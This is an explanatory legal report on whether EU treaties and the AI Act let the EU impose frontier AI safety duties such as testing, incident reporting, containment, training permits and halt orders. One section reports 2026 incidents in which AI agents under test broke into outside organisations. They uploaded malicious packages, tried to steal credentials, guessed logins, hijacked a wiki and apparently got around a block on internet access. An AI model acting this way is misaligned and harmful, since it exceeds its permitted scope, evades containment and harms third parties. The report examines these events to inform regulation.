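# Grounding frontier AI safety duties in existing EU digital and product law

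## What does the EU need before it can impose a duty on an AI developer?

Frontier AI safety duties are legal obligations on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as having a model tested, guarding it against theft, or ceasing to run it when a public authority tells them to. The European Union (EU), which has 27 member states and its own parliament, executive and court, already imposes some such duties through the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Whether it can impose others depends partly on political will, but first on whether it has the legal power to do so. Unlike a national parliament, which can usually legislate on whatever its constitution does not forbid, the EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power.

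### Conferred powers and the legal basis

Lawyers call this limit the principle of conferral. The Treaty on European Union (TEU) sets out the EU's aims and basic principles, and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lists most of its lawmaking powers. Article 5 of the TEU, in *Title I Common Provisions*, lets the EU act "only within the limits of the competences conferred upon it by the Member States" and leaves all other powers with those states. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, also recognises some powers that the treaties don't state. *Implied powers*, an entry on the EU's official law site, EUR-Lex, describes these as deriving from the express powers or from the EU's objectives. They do not amount to a general power to protect people from AI. Neither treaty mentions artificial intelligence, so any safety duty has to rest on a power that the member states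 wrote for some other purpose.

A law's legal basis is the Treaty article that gives the EU the power to adopt it, and that article also determines the procedure and the voting rule. EUR-Lex's *The European Union's secondary law* explains that every act must have a legal basis that corresponds to its field and must cite it after the words "having regard to". The final text of the AI Act, in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), cites Article 16 TFEU, on the protection of personal data, and Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to make the internal market work. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, cites only Article 114.

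The EU institutions cannot choose whichever legal basis suits them. In 1991 the Court of Justice considered whether a directive on waste from the titanium dioxide industry was an environmental law or an internal market law. The environment article then required every government to agree, while the market article required only a qualified majority, so the choice determined whether a single state had a veto. According to Lexploria, a legal research service, the Court ruled that the choice must rest on factors a court can review, in particular the measure's aim and content, and may not depend on an institution's own conviction about the measure's objective. The Council had used the environment article, and the Court annulled the directive. In a second case, in 1993, the Court reached the opposite result. It held that a law which harmonises market conditions only incidentally cannot use the internal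 market power, according to CVCE's *The choice of the legal basis*.

A law whose real aim and content were military would not become a market law just because its preamble mentioned trade. How far Article 114 can support frontier safety rules is a harder question, with its own case law. If a law rests on the wrong legal basis, member states and EU institutions can ask the Court to annul it, and a developer facing a fine under it could challenge its validity in its defence.

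The EU must also follow two principles when it uses a power. The first, subsidiarity, applies where the EU shares the power with its member states, as it does for the internal market, the environment and consumer protection. The EU may then act only if the states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the EU can achieve it better. National parliaments can object to a draft within eight weeks, and objections worth a third of their votes force a review. However, the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* counts only three such reviews and cites a 2021 working paper which found that the Court had never struck down a measure on this ground. Subsidiarity is probably a weak obstacle to regulating models that a few companies sell in all 27 states at once.

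Proportionality means that the content of a measure must not go beyond what its objective requires. The *Protocol on the application of the principles of subsidiarity and proportionality* (EUR-Lex, 2016) requires drafters to keep burdens on companies to a minimum and in proportion to the objective. A requirement to seek permission before training a model would therefore need much better evidence of danger than a requirement to report an accident.

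### The levels at which the EU can make a duty

A duty can exist at several levels, from the Treaties down to informal guidance. The level determines who writes the duty and whether a company may lawfully ignore it.

| Level | Who adopts it | Does it bind a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | All member states, which negotiate and ratify it | Rarely by itself; it supplies the power for a law |
| Regulation | Normally Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Yes, directly, in every member state |
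| Directive | Normally Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Through the national laws that carry it out |
| Delegated act | The Commission; Parliament or Council can object | Yes, within limits set by the parent law |
| Implementing act | The Commission, usually after a committee of member states has examined the draft | Yes, within limits set by the parent law |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | No, but following it creates a presumption of compliance |
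| Code of practice | For AI models, independent experts draft it and the Commission assesses it | No, but it offers a recognised way to show compliance |
| Guidelines | The Commission | No |

The Commission is the EU's executive, Parliament is directly elected, and the Council is made up of ministers from the national governments. A regulation suits a handful of companies with worldwide products better than a directive, because a directive leaves each state to write its own version, generally within two years according to the European Commission's *Types of EU law*. Regulations can pass quickly. The Commission proposed the latest changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted them on 8 July 2026. But those changes were meant to simplify an existing law, and a new set of duties would give Parliament and the Council more to negotiate.

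Delegated acts are quicker still, which makes them attractive for a technology that changes every few months. But Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* allows them to supplement or amend only "non-essential elements" of a law, and the law itself must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power. For example, the 2026 amendment lets the Commission identify cases where other product laws already give equivalent protection and limit the AI Act's requirements there, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. That is a real power over details, but it is hard to see how a system of permits for training runs could count as non-essential.

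Implementing acts serve the narrower purpose of setting uniform conditions, such as a common procedure, for applying an existing law. The EU can also issue a decision, which binds the persons to whom it is addressed, such as an order for one developer to withdraw one model. The Commission can issue such an order only if a law already gives it the power to do so, even when the model looks dangerous.

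Texts below these levels are not binding, but companies and officials pay close attention to them. The European Commission, in its published answers to questions about the AI Act, calls standards "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty". CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies drafting the standards for high-risk AI systems, missed their August 2025 deadline. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the legislature postponed the binding rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late.

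The Code of Practice for general-purpose models has a similar half-official standing. Independent experts chaired its drafting, nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, and the Commission and a board of member-state representatives confirmed that following it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories; X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta is still bound by the AI Act and has to show compliance by some other means.

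Guidelines rank lowest, because they can clarify a duty that the law already contains but cannot create a new one. The Commission has issued them to tell companies how it reads the law, for example on the Act's definition of an AI system.

### How EU product law works

The AI Act takes its method from the law on products such as toys, machines and medical devices. The legislature sets essential requirements, which describe the result (a machine must not crush its operator), and leaves the engineering to standards. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. It may use another method, but then it must prove that it meets the requirements.

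Before selling the product, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the requirements. It may do this itself for many products, but must hire an outside examiner for riskier ones. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that for high-risk AI systems, a national authority designates these examiners, called notified bodies, and each must be independent of the company whose system it assesses.

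Once a product is on the market, national market surveillance authorities can ask for documents, evaluate the product and impose fines. If it proves dangerous, they can generally order a withdrawal, which stops further supply, or a recall, which brings back what customers already have. These powers can be used only if member states have set up the authorities. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points for the AI Act, the Commission's list had entries for eight of the 27 states, by Marcelin's count.

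General-purpose AI models follow a variant of this scheme. The Commission alone polices them, through its AI Office, and no notified body examines a model before its release. As with other products, the law normally begins to apply when a model is placed on the market, meaning when it is first supplied on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission's own account of the AI Act excludes research and development before release. This exclusion is much less clearly sensible for a frontier model than for a toy. A toy prototype harms nobody outside the workshop, but a company can use a frontier model on its own computers for months before any customer sees it.

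### Who the frontier developers are

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In EU law it will usually be the provider of a systemic-risk model, which the AI Act presumes to be any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The obvious examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are all American, as are Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral AI, based in Paris, is the best-known European company in the field.

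The EU regulates foreign companies through the products they sell in the EU. The AI Act covers anyone, "inside and outside the EU" in the Commission's words, who places a model on the EU market, wherever their head office or data centre is. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a fine can far exceed what a company earns from its European customers. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

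This gives the EU considerable leverage over companies that want European business, but much less over a model that its developer never offers in Europe or uses only internally.

### Five example duties

Safety proposals for frontier AI vary a great deal, and "regulating AI" is too vague a phrase to test a Treaty power against. Five specific duties make the comparison easier:

1. Independent testing before release: a developer must give an outside evaluator enough access to test a new model for dangerous capabilities, and must wait for the results before supplying the model to anyone in the EU.
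2. Reporting of incidents during testing: a developer whose model breaks out of a test environment must notify the AI Office within a fixed number of days, even if no customer has ever used the model.
3. Containment and security during training and internal deployment: a developer must protect the model's files against theft and prevent the model from reaching outside systems without permission while staff train it or use it in-house.
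4. Prior authorisation of the largest training runs: a developer must apply to a public authority before starting a run above a set amount of computation, and may not begin until the authority agrees.
5. Obedience to an order to halt: when a competent authority orders it, a developer must stop training, using or supplying a named model by the stated deadline.

Regulators and legislators have already taken steps towards several of these. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the AI Office's first formal requests for information, sent in late August 2026, which asked model providers about security and independent external evaluations. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In the United States, Soares writes, lawmakers have proposed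 that developers build in a "kill switch" to suspend or shut down a model in the face of severe risks. However, a request for information is much weaker than a duty to submit to testing, and a kill switch is of limited use to an authority that cannot order anyone to use it.

The duties also apply at different times relative to the sale. Independent testing comes just before release, when product law offers an obvious basis for requiring it. A training permit comes much earlier, when there may be no product and the developer may not have decided whether to offer one in Europe. An order to halt could come at any stage, and its legal basis may differ between a model on sale and one still in training. Each route, from the AI Act as it stands to a new international agreement, should therefore be judged by which of these five duties it can support and at what stage.

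## What does the AI Act already require of frontier developers?

Some of the five example duties already exist in EU law, at least in part, because Chapter V of the AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models. Every provider of such a model must document it and respect copyright. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the text as amended in July 2026. The amendment made few changes to these duties and rather more to how the Commission enforces the Act.

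### Which models fall into the top class

Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also decide to classify a model this way if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. It may do so on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the AI Office.

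Because capabilities are hard to measure and open to dispute, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text or other data it learns from. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to correct the model, which gives the factor of 6.

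Suppose a developer trains a model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations

That falls 10% short of the threshold. However, the Act counts the cumulative total. According to Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, an article by a legal scholar at Stockholm University, the count includes computation spent on generating synthetic training data and on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main run. If those steps take another 2 × 10^24 operations, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. (Carey describes the threshold as a number of operations per second, but it is a total, so a developer cannot stay below it by using slower chips.)

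The threshold is quickly becoming outdated. Carey cites an estimate that about 25 models had passed it by 2025. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter had expected the strictest duties to fall on only 5 to 15 companies. Their statement appears in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In it, they warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years, and urge the Commission to raise it or find measures other than computation. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

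The presumption can also miss dangerous models. As Carey points out, a developer can use more computation when the model answers questions, which may make it more capable without adding to the training total. The training total is a poor measure of danger, and is useful mainly because a developer can calculate it before training begins.

### Notifying the Commission

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. Notice can therefore be due before release, although how far the Act applies at that stage is disputed. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The Commission says it can accept this if the model is not among the most advanced, but the provider has to make the case, and if its arguments are too weak, the model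 remains classified as posing systemic risk.

The Commission can designate a model even without a notification from the provider. It can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex that include the model's size, the quality of its training data, its autonomy and its reach among business users. Carey objects that the annex includes no guidance on how to weigh these criteria against each other. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

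Article 52 doesn't require a developer to wait for the Commission to respond before it trains or sells a model. The Commission receives information and publishes a list of systemic-risk models, but it does not issue permits.

### An open definition of systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many companies and products that build on the model.

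The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it describes one bank's failure spreading to others through the links between them. Carey argues that lawmakers stretched it to cover almost anything a powerful model might do to society, and so turned their own uncertainty into a legal category. The definition of high-impact capabilities is circular in practice, because a model qualifies by matching the best models, which keep changing. A developer therefore cannot tell from the law which risks it has to prevent.

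Carey compares this with EU fishing rules that set the mesh size of nets to spare small fish. Scientists later questioned catching the larger fish, because it may have harmed the genetic stock. A regulator that depends on unsettled science can write a mistake into law, and the science of how general-purpose models may affect society is much less settled than fisheries biology.

Someone still has to decide what the category contains, and Carey's second worry is that the developers will do it. They have most of the expertise, and they may favour risks that they can measure. Carey's evidence was the third draft of the Code, which moved risks to fundamental rights into a list for "potential consideration". The final text partly bears this out. Signatories must consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but the four risks they must always assess are:

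- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs.

There is still a good case for an open definition. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while the legislature was still negotiating. A closed list of dangers from 2021 would probably have been out of date before the law took effect. Carey concedes that detailed rules make it harder for regulators to adapt, and does not argue for leaving these models unregulated. Open standards are also common in safety law, where a duty to take reasonable care can apply to machines invented after the legislature wrote it.

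The criticism matters most for enforcement. If the Commission fines a developer for failing to reduce a systemic risk, it must be able to tell a court what the risk was and what an adequate response would have looked like. This should be easier for a missed incident report or an unprotected server, because those failures depend much less on what "systemic" means.

### Documents and a European representative

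Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models. The provider must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is a systemic-risk model, so the exemption does not help a developer that lets anyone download its most powerful model.

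Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. This gives the AI Office a contact in Europe, which is useful because most frontier developers are in the United States.

### The four duties for systemic-risk models

Article 55 contains the rules closest to what people usually mean by frontier safety.

1. Evaluation: the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
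2. Risk assessment and mitigation: the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development as well as from its sale and use.
3. Incident reporting: the provider must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
4. Cybersecurity: the provider must adequately protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

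These duties are binding but very short. Article 55 does not specify who should carry out the evaluation, how much risk is too much, or how many days "without undue delay" allows. The Act's definition of "serious incident" is also awkward here, because it covers incidents and malfunctions of an AI system, which is a finished application such as a chatbot, while Article 55 regulates the model inside it. To qualify, the incident or malfunction must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't mention the theft of a model.

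### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code's safety and security chapter turns these four duties into procedures. Each signatory writes a safety and security framework, which explains how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

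The framework must define risk tiers as measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For instance, a developer might define a tier at which a model could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and list the safeguards needed before the model reaches it. The developer must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached. Under the Code, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests. If not, it must add safeguards and reassess the risks, and where necessary withhold or withdraw the model.

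This could become a rule for stopping dangerous projects, but the signatory picks the tiers, judges the evidence and decides whether to proceed. The AI Office can challenge the reasoning, which the company must set out in a model report and submit by the time of release. The report may arrive up to 15 business days late if the company sends an interim version and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. Carey's point about delegation seems stronger here than against the Act's definition, because a company under commercial pressure is deciding how much risk the public should bear.

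Outside evaluation is the main check on that judgement. In addition to the developer's own team, the Code requires qualified evaluators who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. They need adequate time, which the Code suggests means at least 20 business days in most cases, and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Developers may be able to use this second exception often, because few organisations have both the skills and the security to do this work.

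A signatory must name the attackers its security is meant to withstand. These must include at least disloyal insiders and outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. Such a group is comparable to a serious criminal gang but much less capable than a major intelligence service. The required measures include encryption, a register of every device that holds a copy of the model, and sandboxes (isolated environments) to reduce the risk of a model copying itself to outside systems. The security commitment does not cover a model that is weaker than one anybody can already download.

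The chapter also sets specific time limits for "undue delay". The period for the first report starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
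| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying-out of a model's weights (its learned parameters) | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The five-day category goes beyond the wording of the Act's definition. Signatories have agreed to report the theft of their models, but a company outside the Code could argue that theft alone is not a serious incident. The Commission might reply that theft is serious harm to property, but it would have to establish that.

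Under the Code, a company may have to review its framework or update its model report after a near miss, but the table's deadlines apply only to actual incidents.

### What a signature changes

Most of the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the whole Code. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it needs another way to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta has not signed any part of the Code.

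Article 55 binds all of them, but signing the Code changes how a company can show that it complies. A signatory may rely on the Code, while Meta must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount of a fine. A signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code does not automatically break the law, but it loses its simplest defence and gives the AI Office an obvious starting point for an inquiry.

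The protection has limits. The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and says they create no presumption of conformity. Only a harmonised standard creates that presumption. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve this kind of code by implementing act, which narrows one possible route to making the Code binding. The Commission can still assess whether a code is adequate.

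### How the AI Office enforces the model rules

The AI Office usually begins by gathering information. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents, and the AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through the provider's programming interface or other technical means.

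Article 93 then allows the Commission to ask a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article attaches no such condition to a restriction or recall, so in an emergency the Commission could arguably request one without an evaluation, provided that it is necessary and proportionate. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

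Article 101 allows fines if a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information, denies access to a model or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% ceiling applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. At a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

The 7% maximum that some press reports give for these providers comes from Article 99, which sets fines of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices such as social scoring. A frontier developer could face this higher maximum if one of its applications involved a prohibited practice, but not for failing to evaluate or secure a model under Article 55.

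Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office received new enforcement powers in August 2026 and began using them within weeks. Its formal requests in late August covered security and independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq. Article 55 does not expressly require outside evaluators, so the AI Office may be finding out whether developers do in practice what the Code describes. It could later argue that state-of-the-art evaluation now includes outside testing. Neither these requests nor the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents appear to have led to a fine, a requested measure or a restriction so far.

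The AI Office's capacity may be a bigger constraint than the law. The Code's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team working on the Act to 200, with higher pay and faster recruitment for technical staff. According to the 2026 amendment's preamble, the Commission should give the AI Office adequate staff and money, subject to the EU's normal budget process.

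### New powers over the products built on models

The amendment did more to strengthen the AI Office's powers over AI systems. Carey had complained that the Act attaches its systemic-risk duties to the model, while the application that brings the model to the public may face little more than transparency rules. Systemic risks can therefore lead to harm through a chatbot that doesn't itself count as a high-risk system.

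The AI Office now has exclusive supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the model and the system. There are exceptions, in particular where a specialised sector authority is already responsible. The Office also supervises AI systems that are part of, or themselves count as, very large online platforms or search engines under EU platform law. According to the preamble, it has the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems. It can inspect premises, impose fines and periodic penalties, and withdraw or recall a system.

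This makes it harder for a large developer to split responsibility between the subsidiary that trains a model and the one that sells the chatbot. But it addresses only part of Carey's point. One authority can now look at the model and the product together, but the amendment did not extend the four systemic-risk duties to the product. An independent company that builds an application on someone else's model generally remains under national supervision.

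### The five example duties for released models

The Act comes closest to imposing the security and reporting duties when a model is already on the EU market. The provider must protect the model against theft and reduce systemic risks from its use. Reducing those risks can reasonably include preventing the model from reaching outside systems without permission. The provider must also report serious incidents involving the model, including those that occur while staff are testing it further. The case for requiring a report is weaker if the model breaks out but harms nobody, because that may count only as a near miss.

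The Act requires developers to test their models but does not clearly require independent testing. Its preamble mentions outside testing only "as appropriate", and the firm commitment to use outside testers comes from the Code, with its two exceptions. Neither text requires a developer to wait for the AI Office to approve the results.

Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a released model across the EU, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The article does not mention ending a training run or shutting down copies that the developer uses internally, so those copies could keep running after a recall.

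The Act requires prior approval for some activities, such as testing high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions, but not for training a general-purpose model. A developer planning a training run of 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold, must notify the Commission about the model but does not need its permission.

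## Does the AI Act reach a model before it is released?

In 2026, models that companies were still testing broke into the computer systems of real organisations. Many were running as agents, using software that let them carry out long tasks on their own, for instance by writing and running code. Article 55 clearly binds providers of systemic-risk models already on the market, but it is much less clear whether it binds developers who have not yet released their models. The incidents have forced the Commission to take a position on this.

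### The testing incidents

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. More than 700 agents took part (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Days later, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests (McNeil, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, 2026). On 18 September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a test, after finding information online and guessing login details that seemed to fall within the test's scope (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

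OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language, but this became public only in September. On 11 May they uploaded hundreds of malicious packages and tried to steal users' credentials through a previously unknown flaw, according to researchers cited by Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI confirmed the incident but said its agents had used the platform to reach the internet for harmless tasks. Both accounts may be true, since an agent could attack a service only to get around a block on internet access.

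The companies reported these incidents inconsistently. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission privately about the July incidents before publishing them, according to officials at a briefing that Euronext covered. But OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It did file one on another case, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts. The Commission would not say when it received that report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It is unclear which obligation OpenAI filed it under, so the filing doesn't show that the company accepts a legal duty to report what its models do in testing.

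### What the text covers

Under Article 2, the Act applies to a company that places an AI system on the market or puts it into service. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market.

Placing on the market means the first commercial supply in the EU, which can be free of charge. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, either to whoever will use it or for the provider's "own use in the Union". A developer that gives its Paris staff a new coding assistant has therefore arguably put a system into service, even if no customer sees it. The Act has no equivalent rule for the model inside the assistant, but the duties in Article 55 attach to the model.

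Several exclusions widen this gap. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(6) exempts any system or model developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before a system or model reaches the market or enters service.

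Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but that may not bring the 2026 incidents under the Act. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A developer whose model broke out of a simulation would reply that it never ran such a trial. The Commission would have a somewhat stronger argument if the developer had left the test connected to the internet.

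### The case for covering internal deployment

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) is a legal commentary that covers the arguments on both sides. Pistillo submitted it in May 2026, before the incidents became public, and focused mainly on models that companies use internally, sometimes for months. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and Anthropic gave staff provisional versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during the later stages of its training. Pistillo also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates frontier models, that the best internal models are on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

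He finds four ways in which Article 2(1) could cover an AI system that a company uses only internally:

- Under point (a), a provider puts a system into service when it supplies it for its own use in the EU. The definition does not distinguish between internal and external users, and the provider's head office can be anywhere.
- Point (a) also covers placing a system on the market. Commission guidance on product law describes commercial activity as supply in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation includes use in a trader's own business. Supplying a system to one's own staff might therefore count.
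- Under point (b), the Act applies to deployers in the EU, and a deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority. European staff of an American developer could qualify.
- Under point (c), the Act applies to foreign providers and deployers if the system's output is used in the EU. An American laboratory might run an internal research system at home and send the results to colleagues in Europe.

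The argument from own use rests on the most natural reading of the text. Pistillo himself doubts the second argument, because it stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and leaves little difference between that term and "putting into service". The arguments from deployers and output fit the wording quite well but do little for frontier safety, because they bring a system, or the people using it, within the Act, while the Article 55 duties fall on the provider of a systemic-risk model.

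Pistillo therefore needs a way to get from the system to the model, and he finds one in Recital 97. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of a law's preamble, which explain its articles.) His argument runs as follows:

1. Developers seldom use a bare model internally. They build it into a system with access to code, computing power and other tools, because the model could do little useful work without them.
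2. When a developer supplies that system to its staff in the EU, it puts the system into service.
3. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The duties for models then apply as well.

This would leave out only internal models that a developer has not built into a system. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would oddly apply the Act to an internal system built on a narrow, fairly weak model but not to one built on the company's most powerful general-purpose model. He acknowledges the possible reply that some lawyers see the duties for models as a lighter regime anyway.

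A court would have at least three objections to consider.

A recital can help judges interpret an article, but it cannot depart from that article. Pistillo makes this point himself about a different recital, and it applies here too, because Articles 2 and 3 contain no rule that internal use places a model on the market.

Recital 97 also has a limit, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The model duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that summarises staff meetings would be exempt, but one that writes much of the code for the company's commercial products might not be. Pistillo also notes that the Commission's guidelines list use for "internal processes" among their examples of placing a model on the market.

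The biggest practical weakness is the phrase "in the Union". Pistillo accepts that its meaning is unclear. If the phrase requires use by people in the EU, an American developer could avoid the duties until release by keeping its newest model away from its European offices.

### How far the exclusions go

The research exemption in Article 2(6) probably does not cover a general-purpose model that its developer also intends to sell, because it applies only to models whose sole purpose is scientific research. Recital 25 confirms that other systems remain within the Act even if somebody uses them for research.

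The harder case is a model that a company builds only to automate its own AI research. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which draws a similar line. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can involve a pilot plant or full-scale production. He infers that the work's scale and purpose both matter. Training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently in the next training run would be product-oriented.

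The analogy is helpful but not decisive. As Pistillo notes, the Large Hadron Collider is plainly scientific but enormous, so scale may be a poor guide to what counts as science. Purpose is also hard to judge, because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in next year's product. A developer could also cite the EU's data protection law, whose preamble describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work.

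Article 2(8) is a more serious obstacle, because the companies were testing their models. Pistillo reads the exclusion as lasting until the provider first puts the system into service, internally or externally. It is unclear whether the exclusion covers everything before that point, from early experiments through the main training run to later safety training.

On this reading, it matters when a company starts using a model for its own work. Suppose OpenAI's engineers, including some in the EU, were already using a model for their daily work when agents built on it attacked Hugging Face. Article 2(8) would not protect OpenAI in that case, but it probably would if the model had never left the testing team.

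### "Development" in Article 55

Article 55 covers systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's development. Most development happens before the first sale, so the word "development" seems to add little if the duty begins only at release.

The word "development" can reasonably be read as compatible with a duty that begins on the day of sale. A risk can stem from development and cause harm much later, for example if somebody tampers with the training data and the model then misbehaves for customers. Developers also keep training models after release. But the requirement to notify the Commission early, sometimes before release, makes this reading less convincing.

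Pistillo deals with Article 55 only in a footnote, where he separates two questions: whether duties apply to a model covered by the Act before its public release, and whether the Act covers a purely internal model at all. The word "development" in Article 55 helps answer the first question but not the second, because Article 55 cannot apply to a model that Article 2 excludes.

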